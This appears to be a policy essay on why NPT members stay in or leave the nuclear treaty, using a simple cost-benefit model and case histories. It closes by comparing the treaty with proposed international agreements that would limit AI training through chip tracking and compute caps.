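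If membership made no difference, the chance that all four successes would fall outside the treaty is 15 in 330, or about 5 per cent, which many researchers would call only just statistically significant. But North Korea left with spent fuel that it had produced as a member, and soon had a weapon. If it is counted as a success for the members, the chance of a gap at least this wide between members' and non-members' success rates rises to 18 per cent. It is also disputed whether Argentina and Brazil wanted bombs at all. If they are left out and North Korea is still counted as a failure, the chance drops below 1 per cent. Each of these results rests on a defensible classification of the cases.

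Members are also hard to compare with non-members because nearly every state has joined the treaty. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never have, and South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear industry. Useful comparisons therefore come mostly from before the mid-1990s, when many states were still deciding whether to join. Over the same period the Cold War ended and alliances, sanctions and export rules changed, so the effect of joining is hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

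The treaty also affects non-members, though researchers who compare them with members have to assume it doesn't. Suppliers tightened their export rules partly to support the treaty, and those rules made a bomb more expensive for non-members too. A state may also lose interest in nuclear weapons because a neighbour's membership reassures it, whether or not the state itself joins. If the treaty held back non-members as well as members, comparing the two groups would understate its effect. This error is in the opposite direction to the selection effect, and researchers can't observe a world without the NPT to find out which is larger.

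For that reason, CSIS suggests that the effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that no available data could settle. The ideal experiment would assign states to the treaty at random, but governments decide whether to join and have good reason to hide their motives.

### How large an effect, and on whom?

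Governments that inherited their membership partly avoid this problem, because their leaders did not choose to join. Iran ratified the NPT under the shah, and the revolutionaries who took over in 1979 were still bound by it. CSIS says such leaders may regret the commitment but hesitate to leave, because expelling inspectors would reveal their plans to countries that might punish or attack them. Iran's conduct fits this account, since it stayed in the treaty and halted its coordinated weapons-related work by the end of 2003, after outsiders had exposed Natanz. But the United States had invaded Iraq that March, so the treaty's effect cannot be separated from any effect of the invasion.

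Taken at face value, the best study, by Fuhrmann and Lupu, implies that joining the treaty reduces the chance that a state will seek nuclear weapons by about five-sixths. That is probably too high. As an illustration, if selection still accounted for as much of their result as it did in the Article VIII case, between 31 and 95 per cent, the treaty's own effect would be a reduction of between 4 and 57 per cent. The upper part of that range is easier to defend, because their matching has already removed some of the selection and the NPT screens its members less strictly than the Fund did. A reasonable guess is that the treaty cuts the risk by about half among states that were seriously tempted, though the evidence does not rule out a much smaller effect.

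Joining the treaty could not do much to lower most members' chance of seeking nuclear weapons, which was already close to zero. It should have mattered most to governments that had the engineers and some reason to want a bomb but were undecided, because going ahead after joining meant facing inspections and breaking a public promise.

Among governments that had already decided to seek nuclear weapons, the treaty seems to have affected how they pursued them more than whether they wanted them. Iraq, for example, chose to enrich uranium with calutrons instead of using its inspected reactor fuel.

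## Why has no other member followed North Korea out?

No second member has given notice of withdrawal in the 23 years since North Korea left. Most members never wanted a bomb, so they have had little reason to leave. The few dozen that could produce a weapon within some years have mostly not done so, though several have considered it. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, estimates that a new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average, but that by 2024 none had appeared for more than 15 years.

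Researchers credit several things with keeping other members in the treaty: alliances, sanctions, cooperation between the great powers, trade, moral norms and changes of mind. These explanations overlap, but a simple model helps to separate them because most change a different number in it.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government gains V if it builds a bomb undetected and loses C if others catch it in time to stop it, which happens with probability p. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)V − pC, so it gains on average by cheating when p is below V/(V + C). If V is 10 and C is 15, the threshold is 0.4, so the government will cheat if it sees a 30 per cent risk of being caught in time, but not if it sees a 50 per cent risk.

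The table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| Situation | V | C | p | Cheating pays if p is below | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.40 | +2.5 |
| An ally promises protection | 5 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| The ally also threatens to leave | 5 | 25 | 0.3 | 0.17 | −4.0 |
| Better inspections | 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −2.5 |
| A friendly veto blocks most punishment | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | +5.5 |

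An ally's guarantee lowers V, since a protected state needs its own bomb less. Better inspections raise p above the threshold without changing the threshold itself. A friendly state's veto in the Security Council lowers C, which raises the threshold so far that even the better inspections would no longer deter. At p = 0.5, a state with such a friend would still expect to gain 2.5.

When a state leaves the treaty openly, everyone learns of it at once. The main danger is then that others act before the weapon is ready, rather than that they discover the program. Call the probability that they act r. The state also suffers a certain loss E, such as lost trade or a lost ally, even if it gets its bomb. If V is the value of the bomb and C is the additional loss from being stopped, leaving is worthwhile when r is below (V − E)/(V + C). With V = 10 and C = 15, the threshold is 0.24 if E is 4, and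 if E reaches 10, no risk is low enough.

North Korea had little trade to lose and already had a stock of spent fuel, so its economic losses and risk of attack from leaving were both unusually low. It had also cheated before leaving, which is probably the best order for a government that wants a bomb. Few other members have been in that position. A state starting from nothing would reveal its plans years before it could deter an attack.

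Nobody can measure V or C, and governments misjudge both. Still, the model lets us test each explanation by checking whether the variable it cites is the one that changed.

### Protection and pressure: South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the Nixon administration withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, cutting American troops there from about 61,000 to about 40,000. North Korean commandos had tried to kill President Park Chung-hee three years earlier. Lind and Press (2025) trace Park's nuclear weapons programme to the withdrawal and to the Nixon Doctrine, which told allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. Work began in earnest in 1972, and by 1974 South Korea had a French contract for the design of a reprocessing plant. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country had stayed about the same, so Park seems to have judged the American security guarantee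 by the number of troops.

In late 1974, American officials worked out that South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, was pursuing nuclear weapons. They threatened to cut off loans for a South Korean power reactor, hinted that the whole partnership was at stake, and pressed France and Canada to withhold equipment. They also offered reassurance about the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up its planned French reprocessing plant the next year. Ratification can't have stopped the programme, because work was still going on at the time.

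Taiwan's programme was harder to stop. It began in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, and was under way when Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970. By the calculation used earlier for Yongbyon, Taiwan's 40-megawatt research reactor, bought from Canada, could have made about 9 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity.

The United States secretly confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In 1977 the State Department even drafted the reply it wanted from Taiwan's premier, the Carnegie Endowment reports. He accepted the main demands that April, including shutting down the reactor. In late summer 1978 visiting American inspectors found signs of a secret enrichment programme. Washington stopped that too, then broke off formal relations with Taiwan to recognise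 China. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists started building a laboratory that could separate plutonium. The United States had it closed in 1988, after the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, left for America.

Both governments had an American defence treaty when they started their nuclear programmes, so a promise of protection did not prevent either one. They started when they began to doubt the promise, and stopped when Washington threatened to take away something they needed. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) draws a similar conclusion from West Germany between 1954 and 1969, arguing that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as promise to defend it. A change of government also mattered in West Germany, which signed the NPT a month after Willy Brandt, who favoured the treaty, became chancellor.

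Alliances also can't explain why states without them stay in the treaty. Egypt fought four wars with Israel, which has nuclear weapons, and nobody has promised to defend Egypt. It ratified the treaty in 1981 and has stayed in.

### The threat of sanctions

Egypt depends on the United States, which has given it more than a billion dollars a year in military aid for decades. Nicholas Miller thinks this kind of dependence is what matters. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting safeguards. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these laws stopped few existing programmes but deterred other states from starting them.

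Most of the success of threatened sanctions would be invisible, because the threat deters governments that depend on American trade, aid or protection from ever starting a weapons program. Those that start anyway are isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them fail. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would conclude that sanctions do not work. Selection also distorts the NPT's record, but in the opposite direction, making the treaty look stronger than it is.

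The timing fits, since nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. But the NPT was also gaining members in those years, and exporting countries were tightening their rules. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) attributes much of the pace of proliferation to competition among suppliers, because fewer states can buy what they need when suppliers act as a cartel. All three changes came at about the same time, so the decline doesn't tell us much about the effect of any one of them.

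Taiwan is the better test because it was already cheating. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues that a credible threat can stop even a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. That fits Taiwan in 1977 well, but it explains neither the signs of enrichment that inspectors found a year after the new laws took effect nor the laboratory of the 1980s. American intelligence deserves at least as much credit as the threat. The model multiplies the punishment, C, by the chance of being caught, p, so even a terrible punishment does little to deter a state that expects to hide.

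Pakistan is harder for the theory to explain. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, later explained that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of historians' reviews). The United States resumed aid, and Pakistan went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

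The threat may now be weakening. Bell et al. (2023) argue that every source of American leverage over would-be nuclear states is declining, so Washington will have to offer more in each deal. Miller is generally less alarmed but agrees that sanctions are losing leverage, because states have learned to insulate their economies and have seen American governments abandon deals. Both concerns apply more to adversaries than to allies, who still need American protection.

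### Did the great powers do it together?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give the superpowers a larger role. Each superpower had learned that a new nuclear state disrupted its own alliances, and neither wanted to take on the burden of stopping proliferation while the other took advantage. They therefore colluded and coerced the states that resisted. Coercion was practical only because most states complied willingly in return for the treaty's other benefits. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

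During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were evidently able to work together against the spread of nuclear weapons, though they agreed on little else. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa, which shut the site without a test. Moscow also made NPT membership a condition of selling reactors to North Korea in 1985.

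South Africa built nuclear bombs despite outside pressure, though the pressure kept it from testing or revealing them. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux's collection, doubts that trouble within their alliances led the superpowers to collude on non-proliferation. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also argues that Cold War strategy took priority whenever it conflicted with non-proliferation, and Pakistan's case supports this.

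The great powers' joint enforcement of the treaty has since broken down. Russia and China shield Iran and North Korea in the Security Council, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system. If joint enforcement had been the main thing keeping members in the treaty, some should now be preparing to leave. Only Iran clearly is, though governments may need more than a few years to respond.

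### Exports and taboos

The American political scientist Etel Solingen points to domestic politics. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), she argued that leaders who rely on exports and foreign investment to stay in power avoid nuclear weapons because a bomb would scare off customers and lenders, while leaders whose supporters depend on closed markets and state spending have less to fear.

Argentina and Brazil fit the trade explanation well. Both dropped their suspicious nuclear work as they opened their economies around 1990, agreed to inspect each other, and later joined the NPT. But they had also replaced military rulers with elected ones and stopped seeing each other as enemies, so trade was only part of the reason. South Korea fits badly, because Park was running one of the world's fastest export drives when he started his programme in 1972. His economic strategy did not stop him from wanting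 a bomb, but it did allow American officials to threaten to withhold loans.

The argument from norms is that having nuclear weapons is no longer considered respectable. But even in Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, revulsion against these weapons was real but competed with other concerns. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and did not ratify it until 1976. Some of its leaders complained that the treaty permanently ranked Japan below declining powers such as Britain, and others first wanted American assurances and better inspection terms. In a 1976 poll, almost half of Japanese respondents were uneasy that their country had no nuclear weapons.

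Japan also shows how much the treaty allows. At the end of 2024 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than a thousand significant quantities, all of it lawful and under inspection. A government that can keep the option of building a weapon while staying in the treaty would gain little by leaving and lose a good deal.

Miller finds little support in the research for the related worry that the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm will drive others out. The research suggests that American disarmament policy did not greatly influence whether key countries committed themselves to the regime. Frustrated governments have also found another outlet in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened in 2017 and bans the weapons for everyone. More than 70 states have joined it without leaving the NPT.

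### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six by the end of the 1980s, made from highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. He told parliament in March 1993 that the weapons had existed. Between those dates, inspectors checked how much enriched uranium the country's plants had made.

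The threat to South Africa had faded before it dismantled its bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet Union was retreating from Africa. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white government also did not want to hand a nuclear arsenal to the African National Congress, which it expected to win power. In the model's terms, V had fallen sharply, while the disadvantages of keeping the weapons were still large.

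The NPT did not cause South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons, since the country joined only after dismantling them. Membership was useful once the decision had been made, because inspectors could then confirm South Africa's account. The case offers a modest lesson about exit. If a government can conclude that six finished bombs aren't worth keeping, it is less surprising that many others have decided not to build any.

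### Inspections can be dangerous to accept

In the model, better inspections only raise p. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they also reveal information an enemy could use to attack. An inspector who can tell whether a base holds banned weapons also learns where the guards stand and how strong the walls are.

An agreement therefore requires the inspected state to be open enough for its rival to trust that it isn't cheating, but not so open that the rival is tempted to exploit what it learns. No agreement is possible if the rival needs more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. Their mathematics also implies that if openness carried no military risk, the two sides could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

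Iraq after 1991 is their main example. It no longer had banned weapons by the late 1990s, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspection teams. A thorough search meant entering the palaces where Saddam lived and questioning the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons and guarding him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had banned weapons, and invaded.

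Suppose, in the model, that admitting inspectors exposes an honest state to an expected loss of 3. The state will refuse them whenever the resulting suspicion would do it less harm than that, even though it is not building a bomb. Refusal is then poor evidence of a bomb programme, particularly if the state's enemies have recently attacked it. Iran makes this argument today about its bombed sites.

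Iraq was an extreme case, and fear wasn't its only reason for hiding things, since it also hoped to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Most NPT members have no enemy looking for targets. The sites inspected under the treaty are also relatively safe to show, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and mostly civilian, whereas checking a ban on assembling warheads would mean searching military bases. The inspectors work for an international agency rather than a rival, which Coe and Vaynman see as a possible way out of the dilemma, provided both sides trust the agency to keep what it learns secret.

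Careful inspection design can help too. In the talks on the INF Treaty, American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept the same from the Soviet Union. They settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

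A state that wants nuclear weapons can cheat in secret or leave the treaty. If it cheats, it may have years before anyone notices, but inspectors still have access to its plants. If it leaves and shuts the inspectors out, any punishment comes sooner, but its enemies know less about where to strike.

### Five states that left the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, on 27 December 2025. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five are NATO members that border Russia, and they gave the Russian threat as their reason for leaving, but they are still in the NPT.

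These are democracies with good records of keeping their agreements, and the mine ban had strong moral backing. They left it within four years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their withdrawal weakens the argument that habit or principle keeps such states in the NPT, though some norms may be stronger than others. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, kept the ban.

The five states had more to gain and less to lose by leaving the mine ban than by leaving the NPT. Mines are cheap, and an army can lay them within months. NATO offered no substitute for them, and Russia had never joined the ban, so it could use them freely. Nobody threatened the five with sanctions, and their most powerful ally, the United States, was not a member either. In the model's terms, leaving the mine treaty had an E close to zero and a quick return. A bomb would take years and duplicate what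 NATO already offers, and leaving the NPT to build one would put at risk the alliance that makes it unnecessary.

Ukraine is the more striking case because it has no such protection. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and bars a state at war from leaving until the fighting ends. But it has not tried to leave the NPT. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, but explained within hours that he meant membership. Ukraine depends on Western weapons to survive, and would probably lose some of them if it started building a bomb.

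### Who is talking about a bomb now?

South Korea has the most public debate about acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea's growing arsenal may soon be able to reach American cities, and Lind and Press describe South Korean doubts about the American guarantee as a recurring feature of the alliance. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of respondents wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol had raised that possibility in January 2023. Three months later, in a milder version of the 1975 bargain, the United States offered regular consultation on nuclear planning and visits by its missile submarines, and South Korea restated its commitment to the NPT.

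Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has ruled out a South Korean bomb. But in November 2025 the United States, which had fought in the 1970s to keep reprocessing out of South Korea, agreed to back a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, along with supporting nuclear-powered submarines. If the plants are ever built, South Korea will be able to stay in the treaty while being much closer to having the means to build a weapon, as Japan is.

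Miller expected in 2024 that the United States would be able and willing to keep South Korea and Japan non-nuclear. It is probably still able to, but its willingness is less certain under Trump, who said as a candidate in 2016 that he was open to both countries having nuclear weapons.

Poland's debate is mostly about relying on its allies' nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons, and said he was talking to France about its deterrent. Andrzej Duda, then president, wanted American warheads stationed in Poland. Neither plan would require Poland to leave the NPT under the interpretation NATO has used since the 1960s. Chatham House notes that France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme. This makes a French offer more plausible. A Polish bomb would be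 a last resort, and there is no sign that the government has begun to prepare one.

Saudi Arabia is the most worrying of the three because its restraint is openly conditional. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 and again in 2023 that if Iran got a bomb, his country would have to get one too. Saudi officials want to enrich uranium at home. The kingdom had not accepted the Additional Protocol when it announced in November 2025 that it had completed negotiations on a civil nuclear deal with Washington. In September 2025 it had signed a defence pact with Pakistan, whose defence minister at first suggested that the pact might cover nuclear weapons, then withdrew the remark.

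The pact might make a bomb less valuable to Saudi Arabia, as an American guarantee did for South Korea. But Miller warns that the great powers could be reluctant to press Riyadh while they are competing for its favour, much as Washington was reluctant to press Pakistan in 1980. Iran is the first thing to watch, because Saudi Arabia has given no sign that it would act alone.

### A steady membership and a failing review

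The remaining members have stayed in the treaty, but the conferences at which they review it have gone badly. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods.

| Conference | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote | A package deal: disarmament goals, stronger reviews, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
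| 2000 | Agreed document | The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals |
| 2005 | Nothing of substance | Quarrels over the agenda, Iran, and whether the promises of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | Agreed document | A 64-point plan, and a promise of a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012 |
| 2015 | No document | The United States, backed by Britain and Canada, rejected the terms for that conference, which had never met |
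| 2022 | No document | Russia alone objected, over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies |
| 2026 | No document | The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran, which Iran refused |

The failure of the 2015 review conference began with a bargain made in 1995, when Arab states accepted the treaty's indefinite extension partly in return for a resolution on the Middle East. Twenty years later, they had little to show for it. The later conferences failed because of wars in which a nuclear-weapon state had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

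Such quarrels did not always end in deadlock. In 1985 the superpowers' arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus, according to Chatham House. In 2026 members could not agree even on the procedural part. The American delegate proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran refused.

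According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), at midnight on the last day the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, issued a draft that dropped or softened most of the disputed passages, including one on nuclear sharing. Only the paragraph on Iran was still unresolved. Putting the draft to the conference would have forced the objectors to block it in public. He withdrew it instead, so nobody had to take the blame.

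By then the text had little left in it for anyone to defend. Earlier drafts had restated that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely, but the United Nations account lists this among the passages that were removed. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to the loss of the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, although they were disappointed at the outcome.

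Observers disagree about how much the failed review conferences matter. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that every legal obligation still stands, and the IAEA's inspectors do not need a conference document to do their work. The failure of the 2005 conference led to no withdrawals, and members reached agreement again in 2010. Elbahtimy thinks this reassurance is mistaken because a treaty's strength also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. This is the first time that three conferences in a row have failed, and UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* reports that members last reaffirmed or strengthened their commitments together 16 years ago.

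The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely helps explain why dissatisfied members stay. Before it, they could threaten to let the treaty lapse, which gave the nuclear-weapon states a reason to make promises. Now they can complain at a conference without penalty, or leave and risk serious consequences. Blocking a conference's final document has become the low-risk way for any member to protest, including the nuclear-weapon states. This keeps the membership steady but gives the five nuclear-weapon states little reason to offer anything new.

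The day before the 2026 conference ended, the Netherlands and several other states proposed holding the next one a year early, in 2030. They could not get consensus for that either, so the next conference will be in 2031.

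## What does this record imply for agreements on AI?

Governments and researchers who want limits on artificial intelligence are working to a shorter schedule than the NPT's members. British prime minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027.

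No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become. Several people have drafted one, and some of them borrowed from the NPT.

### The proposals

The Manchester Compact has no published text. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. None of them covers penalties or withdrawal. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, is due to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Trump has already dismissed international guardrails, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High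 IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group which thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe, which might take decades. The draft's preamble is modelled on the NPT's, and its withdrawal clause copies the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also took principles from the NPT.

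Companies train AI systems by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The draft measures groups of chips against the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

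| | NPT | MIRI draft | Manchester Compact, as outlined so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 191 members, five of which may have nuclear weapons | Open to all states; the United States and China form the first council | G20 members |
| Verification | IAEA inspects declared material; wider access is voluntary | Continuous checks on any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Independent experts assess developers |
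| Breach | IAEA Board reports to the Security Council | Council can call for sanctions; any member may use force as a last resort | Not specified |
| Exit | Three months' notice; state may keep its equipment | Twelve months' notice; state gives up its large groups of chips | Not specified |

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) focuses on how such a treaty should end. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, and a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances. The NPT's history somewhat supports a fixed term, because members lost leverage when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. But Finke also warns that AI companies could spend the term preparing to race ahead if they expected the limits to expire.

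Other proposals ask for much less. Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests quarterly talks on dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and interference with nuclear command systems. The newsletter's author, who wrote the proposal with help from an AI model, is sceptical that the politics will allow even that.

### Chips in place of uranium

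Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of firms can make, just as a bomb needs material that few states can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory that goes with them. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it, and in the worst case they could halt production.

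For now, chips are easier to control than uranium, which North Korea could mine at home. This may not last, because China is developing its own chip supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, because the MIRI draft allows running a finished AI system but bans training a large new one. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because today's training methods need much faster connections than ordinary use does. Some of this has worked in tests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could catch, within a day, most training runs disguised as ordinary use, and that disguising them was expensive.

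The comparison with uranium is weaker for setting a limit. The IAEA's significant quantity is based on the physics of a bomb, but nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI, as Scher and colleagues admit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that cap training, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest.

A safe limit would also keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk like that. To slow this, MIRI would ban research that makes training more efficient, and the NPT has no parallel to such a ban. The ban might be possible to monitor, because the leading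 companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. But it would have to cover work that needs little more than a few people and ordinary computers, and the IAEA already struggles to investigate computer studies of warheads.

In one respect, delays in finding a secret store matter less for AI chips than for nuclear material. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a hidden store of them loses value, whereas Syria's hidden uranium was still intact after almost 19 years.

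### How large could a hidden project be?

The published figures are estimates from open sources, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find a site with about 10,000 H100s or more. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In a test they cite, the researcher Joshua Clymer's software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

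A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or an office block, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively hid it, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. As a rough upper bound, they estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner.

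Scher and colleagues broadly agree that intelligence services could probably find 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less optimistic. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts of power, too little to stand out, and argues that a state could hide a project by splitting it among several sites. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site would have the computing power of about 41,000 H100s.

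What a hidden site could do depends on the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, each running at half its top speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. The times in this table extend that calculation.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
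| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

These times ignore the experiments that come before a big run and the losses from linking many chips, but they show how much the choice of limit matters. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat who stayed below 10,000 chips would need years to reach it. With MIRI's limit, the same cheat would need about a day, and inspectors would have to find sites as small as a shipping container to be sure of catching everyone. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to enforce.

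Monitoring an AI agreement would also involve more sites. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s. Most of these are not used to train AI, but inspectors would have to verify that.

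An AI treaty would have a better start than the NPT did because of the chip supply, but its inspectors' job would get harder every year.

### What the leaders would give up

The MIRI draft avoids the NPT's most obvious inequality by applying the same training limit to everyone, including the United States and China.

The draft still gives those two governments special powers. They would make up the first council, see all the inspection data and approve or refuse every large training run. Their companies would also have a head start, because owners could go on using the models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, of which there were between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. In return, other countries would get access to chips that non-members could not buy. Scher and colleagues expect this access, along with American and Chinese influence, to bring in nearly every country.

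The two leading AI states may be harder to satisfy than the rest. When the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the NPT, they asked other states to forgo a weapon that they themselves already had, and neither had to scrap a warhead to join. An AI treaty would ask its two main sponsors to stop first. In that respect it would be closer to New START and the other bilateral arms treaties, which have all lapsed or collapsed.

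The United States is ahead in AI, and a freeze could keep it there. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (Common Dreams) reports that China's commerce ministry already accuses the United States of trying to "monopolize computing power". Threats may bring China to negotiate, as American threats moved South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs, but China does not depend on American protection as those two did.

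### A council of two

A Security Council veto usually protects the accused state or its friends, but under the MIRI draft the effect of a veto depends on what the council is deciding.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a large training run cannot start until inspectors from both the United States and China approve it. That is an improvement on the NPT, which sets no ceiling on enrichment. But a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the agreement of every member of the council, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, though the two governments would probably resist it.

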